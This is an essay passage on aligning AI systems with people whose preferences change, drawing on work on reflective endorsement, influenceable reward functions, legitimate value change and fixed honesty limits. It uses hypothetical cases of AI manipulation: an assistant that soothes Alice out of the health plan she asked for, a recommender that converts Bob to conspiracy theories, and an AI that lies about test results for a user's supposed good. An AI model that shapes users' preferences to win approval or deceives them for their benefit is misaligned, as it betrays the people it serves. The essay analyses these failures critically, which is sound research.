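No one can yet model a person well enough to predict where decades of reflection would take her. It is much easier to let her use an AI system for a while and then ask whether she approves of how things went. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make such approval one of five conditions on AI systems that deal with people over long periods. They write θ for a person's preferences, which range from passing wants to lasting values and can change at every step. If τ is the whole course of the interaction and T is the time at which it ends, they require that

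D(τ; θ_T) < ε

Here D is the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by the preferences she has at the end. It is high if she thinks some readily available alternative would have been better. ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. Kanwal and Tran use her final preferences because people often come to regret what pleased them at the time and to be grateful for things they resented. A pupil who hated practising scales may be glad at twenty that her teacher insisted.

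The difficulty is that an AI system can help to produce the preferences by which its user judges it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical woman, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it has learned that soothing her worries achieves this better than continual encouragement. Alice goes back to fast food, stops feeling guilty and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome at the start.

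Suppose dissatisfaction runs from 0 to 10 and the designers tolerate anything below 3. The assistant can hold Alice to her plan or soothe her. The table gives invented figures for how dissatisfied she would be with each option, as judged by her initial self and her two possible future selves.

| Who judges | Holding her to the plan | Soothing her |
|---|---|---|
| Alice at the start | 2 | 9 |
| Alice after being held to the plan | 4 | 8 |
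| Alice after being soothed | 7 | 1 |

Kanwal and Tran's condition compares each course of action only with the Alice it would produce. Holding her to the plan scores 4 and fails, because the healthier Alice thinks a few more takeaways would have done no harm. Soothing her scores 1 and passes. The condition therefore rules out the assistant that did as she asked and allows the one that changed her mind. Her two possible later selves also disagree with each other, as the fourteen-year-old's did.

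Kanwal and Tran combine this condition with others that would prevent some manipulation. One forbids the system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences, so the assistant couldn't tell Alice that fast food is harmless. But this condition doesn't cover moral disagreement. The assistant could still manipulate Alice by saying only true things about the pleasures of eating and the misery of worrying, just as Carlsmith's novel turned altruists into egoists without any falsehoods.

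Another condition limits how far and how fast the system may move a person's preferences from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as no intervention. This could work against Alice, even though it seems to be the natural protection for her. She asked for help because she expected to slip. Without an assistant she might well have returned to fast food anyway, in which case the condition would favour soothing her over keeping her to the plan, because the plan would take her further from the baseline. Kanwal and Tran accept that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline for cases such as addiction, and suggest that an AI tutor might be compared with a human one. But to choose a baseline for Alice, the designers would already need a view about whether the change she asked for was an improvement.

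Another condition limits conflict between a person's passing wants and her deeper commitments. Soothing Alice does well on this condition too, since she no longer feels torn. The remaining condition, which is more helpful, is that when the system is unsure what someone really wants, it should keep her options open, including her ability to develop different beliefs and preferences later. An assistant that followed this rule would at least avoid making Alice's new contentment hard to reverse. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that none of this determines what the system should do until somebody decides which changes in people's preferences are improvements.

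### Influenceable rewards

Carroll and colleagues had already given the problem a general mathematical form. In the standard model of an AI that learns by trial and error, a fixed *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the AI chooses actions to maximise the expected total. In their version, the reward function depends on the state of the person the AI serves, and the AI's actions can change that state, so the AI has to satisfy preferences that it can also alter.

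In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone, which scores zero. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at 100. Showing him conspiracy theories for three rounds therefore gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If the AI maximises the total, using the score Bob gives at the time of each round, it will convert him whenever there are more than two rounds. They argue that recommender systems trained to collect clicks over long periods have much the same incentive.

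Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him. But if he had believed conspiracy theories when the AI arrived, it would keep feeding them to him forever, an effect Carroll and colleagues call *lock-in*. They describe a similar danger with a therapy chatbot. If its designers fit it to the preferences of a man named Charlie while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage those patterns, even though he would have come to question them.

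The figures in Bob's case could also describe Phelps-Roper. As a committed member of Westboro, she might have scored a stranger's attack on her church at −100, and after leaving she might have scored the same message at 100. Carroll and colleagues note that one can change the story and keep the mathematics, and an influence that looked sinister may look desirable. So no rule that refers only to the scores and how they change can separate her case from Bob's, even if it seems that his original preferences count and his later ones don't because the AI corrupted him.

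Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for an AI whose users' preferences can change, and concluded that each one either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious, as Kanwal and Tran describe it, approves a course of action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might have. This always permits doing nothing but rules out much else. An AI held to this standard would never have shown Phelps-Roper the strangers' messages, because she was a zealot at the time and would have objected. Carroll and colleagues don't consider the problem hopeless, since people manage to help friends whose values are changing without a theory of how to do it. But an AI, unlike a friend, could influence a billion people at once and test thousands of phrasings to find the one that works.

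### Legitimate value change

In a 2023 series of essays on value change and AI, Nora Ammann argued that people's values are malleable and that whether a change in them is legitimate depends on how it comes about. She also argued that AI systems could cause illegitimate changes even if nobody intended it. Roughly, a change is more legitimate the more the person can steer it, and less legitimate the more the process weakens her ability to question or refuse it. Callard's music student, who chose her class and can drop it, is a good example of legitimate change.

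This separates some of the cases. Phelps-Roper could answer the strangers, block them, or check their claims against her Bible, and she argued with them for years. Alice didn't know that her assistant was working on her worries, so she had no chance to object. But Drain's opposite conversion also seems to pass, since he could have left whenever he liked. Legitimacy is therefore different from the authority that step 3 of the argument requires. If a change is legitimate, nobody wronged the person by changing her, but it doesn't follow that her new values overturn her old ones.

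That may be enough for a designer. She needs to know what her system is allowed to do to people, and she can forbid hidden or inescapable influence without deciding which values are best. The distinction will become harder to apply as AI systems get better at predicting people. An AI that knew how Alice would respond to every possible remark could invite her to object at each step and still determine which values she ended up with.

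### Reflection in practice

Developers have built a few small systems that prompt people to reflect and then learn from their answers. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), 21 people judged whether a blue figure on a small grid was behaving respectfully as it gathered apples and rubbish among orchards owned by different figures. Each participant commented on a few examples. A language model then guessed which features she was relying on, suggested others, and asked why they did or didn't matter to her. The system used the whole conversation to predict her judgements of new cases.

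The reflective system's predictions were right 68 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for a version without the reflective dialogue. (These figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50.) A small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own judgements also reached 59 per cent, but one trained on everybody's judgements reached only 48, because people meant such different things by respect. In a second study, nine people decided whom a driverless car should endanger, and the reflective version scored 65 per cent against 53. Participants agreed more in this study, and simple networks did better than either version, scoring 79 per cent when trained on one person's judgements and 77 per cent when trained on everyone's. However, the networks needed 30 examples from each person, while the reflective system used six. Blair and colleagues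 used GPT-3.5, already an old model, so a newer one might do better.

The effect of the dialogue is less clear. Participants judged the test cases after talking to the system, and in interviews some said that its suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The system may have predicted their judgements better partly because it had persuaded them that the features it mentioned mattered. A good question often helps people discover what they think, but people also argue sincerely for opinions that a trick questionnaire has attributed to them. The participants' agreement afterwards therefore can't show whether the dialogue helped them discover their view or gave them a new one. Researchers could find out more by recording judgements before the dialogue and again some weeks later, and by randomly varying the suggestions people received. If people's definitions of respect followed those suggestions,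 the dialogue would be producing their values more than revealing them.

*Claude's Constitution* also uses the idea of reflective endorsement. Published by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues in January 2026, it describes the character Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. It treats a person's reliance on Claude as acceptable if it is the kind she "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude can simply supply it. If she has said that she wants to get better at programming, the same help might not serve her. If she relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to.

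This standard depends on what a person would endorse, so an assistant doesn't meet it merely by leaving her grateful. Applying it still requires some idea of what good reflection is, and Anthropic partly supplies one by drawing on ordinary human experience of helping and harming. People commonly see flattery, manipulation and the encouragement of unhealthy habits as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. Alice's assistant would fail by that standard whatever she thought at the end. But Claude then relies on common opinion about what is corrosive, and the common opinion within the church in Topeka was that sympathy for outsiders was corrosive. Anthropic also warns that Claude won't always behave as the text describes.

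Anthropic researchers gave the full constitution to four Claude models and asked each of them 25 times whether it endorsed the document, according to a website, also called *Claude's Constitution*, that summarises one of the company's technical reports. Claude Mythos Preview began every answer with a yes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed the document in 48 per cent of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16 per cent. But Anthropic uses the constitution to shape these models, so a yes is weak evidence that the values are good, for the same reason that Alice's satisfaction was. A no might be more informative, because the training would have pushed the model towards a yes.

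### Keeping to what people want now

Given these difficulties, a designer might do better to have the AI respect what people want now, warn them if they seem to be making a mistake, and leave the decision to them. Yudkowsky recommends nearly this for how humans should treat one another. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are poor at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering for each other's good. He makes an exception for a machine powerful enough to grant any wish. If a genie warned someone that their wish would kill them, then granted it because they insisted, it would not in his view have helped them. That is persuasive about fatal wishes, but it doesn't justify an ordinary assistant in overruling people's everyday choices.

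Deferring to a person's present wishes also leaves open which moment's wishes count. When Alice asks for fast food, she contradicts her earlier instruction to the assistant to ignore such requests. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, would look at who set the goal. They contrast "consented guidance", in which someone authorises a system to align her actions with her own higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which others define those goals for her. Alice's original request was clearly an authorisation, but it is less clear whether she can withdraw it. If she can withdraw it at any moment, it is useless against temptation. If she never can, she is in the position of Parfit's nobleman, whose wife had promised to ignore any later change of mind.

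Like the nobleman, she could avoid both by listing in advance the reasons that would release the assistant, such as new medical advice or a wish that lasted for a month. The list would protect her against passing impulses and the assistant's persuasion, as long as the assistant didn't help judge whether she had met the conditions. It wouldn't help with a change in values that she hadn't imagined when she wrote it.

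### Norms, roles and thicker descriptions

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences, whether present or idealised, are the wrong target for AI systems. They proposed that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. A good dietician, for example, follows the standards of her profession rather than trying to maximise her clients' satisfaction on the day they stop seeing her. Alice's assistant could follow the same standards without forecasting what any version of Alice would say, and other people could check whether it was following them.

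Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that people with bad values may negotiate bad standards, which the procedure would then seem to legitimise. The natural reply is that the people affected must take part in the negotiation. Westboro Baptist Church, for example, couldn't have settled the standards for funerals without the mourners. This helps when the victims can speak and the others need their consent, but professions have also sincerely agreed on standards that later looked wrong. In the 1950s, many doctors thought it kind to conceal a cancer diagnosis from the patient. A defender of negotiated norms can say that people revised this standard through further argument, as they should. But then the norms have authority partly because they are open to reflection. The difference is that many actual people do the reflecting, by arguing in public over decades, instead of a machine's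 model of their minds.

Others want AI systems to work with richer descriptions of what people care about. According to Kanwal and Tran, advocates of *full-stack alignment* want to represent norms, roles and obligations in enough detail to keep their meaning as they pass from individuals to organisations and institutions. Such descriptions are often called *thick* models of value. If an assistant's records show only that Alice rates salad 8 and burgers 5, it has no reason not to change her preferences. If they show that she wants to stay well enough to look after her grandchildren, it has a reason to think that soothing her would be a betrayal. Kanwal and Tran object that this approach doesn't explain how to train or control a system, though they also leave many of the measures in their own framework unspecified. A thick description would also help to show what Alice had lost if she stopped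 caring about her health, but it couldn't show that she was wrong to stop.

### A floor that reflection may not override

Kazeev and Phan propose fixed limits instead. An AI should try to be competent, which means solving people's actual problems, but only while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Within those limits, it can adapt to the many reasonable ways people trade one value against another.

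Kazeev and Phan's argument that honesty should be a constraint, not one goal among several, also applies to idealised values. An AI that aimed only at good outcomes would often find lies useful. For example, patients who have too much confidence in a treatment are more likely to keep taking it. Kazeev and Phan compare such lies to flattery, which also deceives people, but for their approval rather than their own good. An AI that aimed at what Alice's idealised self would endorse might tell her that her test results are worse than they are, because that self would be grateful for the fright. If honesty is a constraint, that gratitude doesn't justify the lie.

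Yudkowsky considered such limits in 2004 and refused to build them in. A correspondent worried that a majority of extrapolated humanity might override the rights of a few. Yudkowsky replied that the only record of which rights are inalienable is in human minds, so the AI would have to look there anyway, and that programmers who wrote in their own list would be taking over the world. He asked readers to imagine that members of al-Qaeda were building the AI and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He argued that we wouldn't advise them to write in the principles they were surest of, so we shouldn't write in ours. He thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. But he guessed that humanity's extrapolated volition would adopt its own bill of rights.

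His argument is strong against detailed moral codes, including parts of Kazeev and Phan's floor. They say requiring lawfulness mainly bans helping with things like fraud and bribery and doesn't imply that every law is just, but this reading already takes some judgement about which laws matter. His argument is weaker against requiring honesty. People who disagree about nearly everything can each want the other side's AI not to deceive them. An AI that lies to the people whose wishes it is supposed to extrapolate also spoils its own evidence about how they would develop.

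Kazeev and Phan defend their floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the kind of AI they would want to deal with. Yudkowsky also appeals to reflection, but they differ over whether later reflection may remove limits that earlier reflection set. Anthropic takes a position between them on one such limit. It asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical judgement, even when Claude is confident that it is right, because training is imperfect and may have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing. Anthropic presents this as a priority for the current period of AI development, and expects that parts of its own text will later look mistaken. Humans can therefore revise the limit, but Claude isn't supposed to override it through its own reasoning.

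Yudkowsky thought it might also be necessary to appoint a *Last Judge*, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would review the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it and answer only yes or no. With only a veto, she would have little power to impose her own values. But she would be judging a distant future by present standards, which Yudkowsky recognised as a danger. He suggested that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and that some might have wondered whether ending slavery was such a good idea if it led to them.
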